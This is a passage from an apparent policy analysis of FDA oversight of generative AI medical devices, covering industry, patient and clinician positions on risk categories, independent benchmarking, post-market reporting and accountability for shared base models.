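The Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples. Otherwise, two companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard. It also fears that if a slightly more directive answer moved a device into a much stricter category, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It doesn't want the FDA to assume that a device is riskier just because patients use it, since some tools only prepare them for a later conversation with a doctor. That is a fair point about those tools,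 but it doesn't apply to the insulin tool, whose users may act on its advice within minutes.

Device makers have generally preferred existing rules to new ones. In an earlier debate over generative AI, the trade association AdvaMed told the FDA that outside testing laboratories could duplicate the agency's work and might not understand a product's context well enough to judge it, according to RAPS. The 2026 paper still raises the possibility that independent organisations could run benchmarks and maintain test data. If the laboratories kept their test cases secret, they could reduce the risk that a base model had seen the answers in training, as it may have with public benchmarks.

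Patients have pressed for more openness. According to MedTech Dive, when the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed new requirements. A master file would do little for patients directly, because its contents would stay confidential.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that clinicians' groups want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them. It is reasonable not to hold doctors responsible, since they can't inspect a model's training data. But a device built on a shared base model has two developers. The device maker is responsible to the FDA for the base model, which it may not be able to examine, while the base model's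 developer has that access but need not apply to the FDA for anything.
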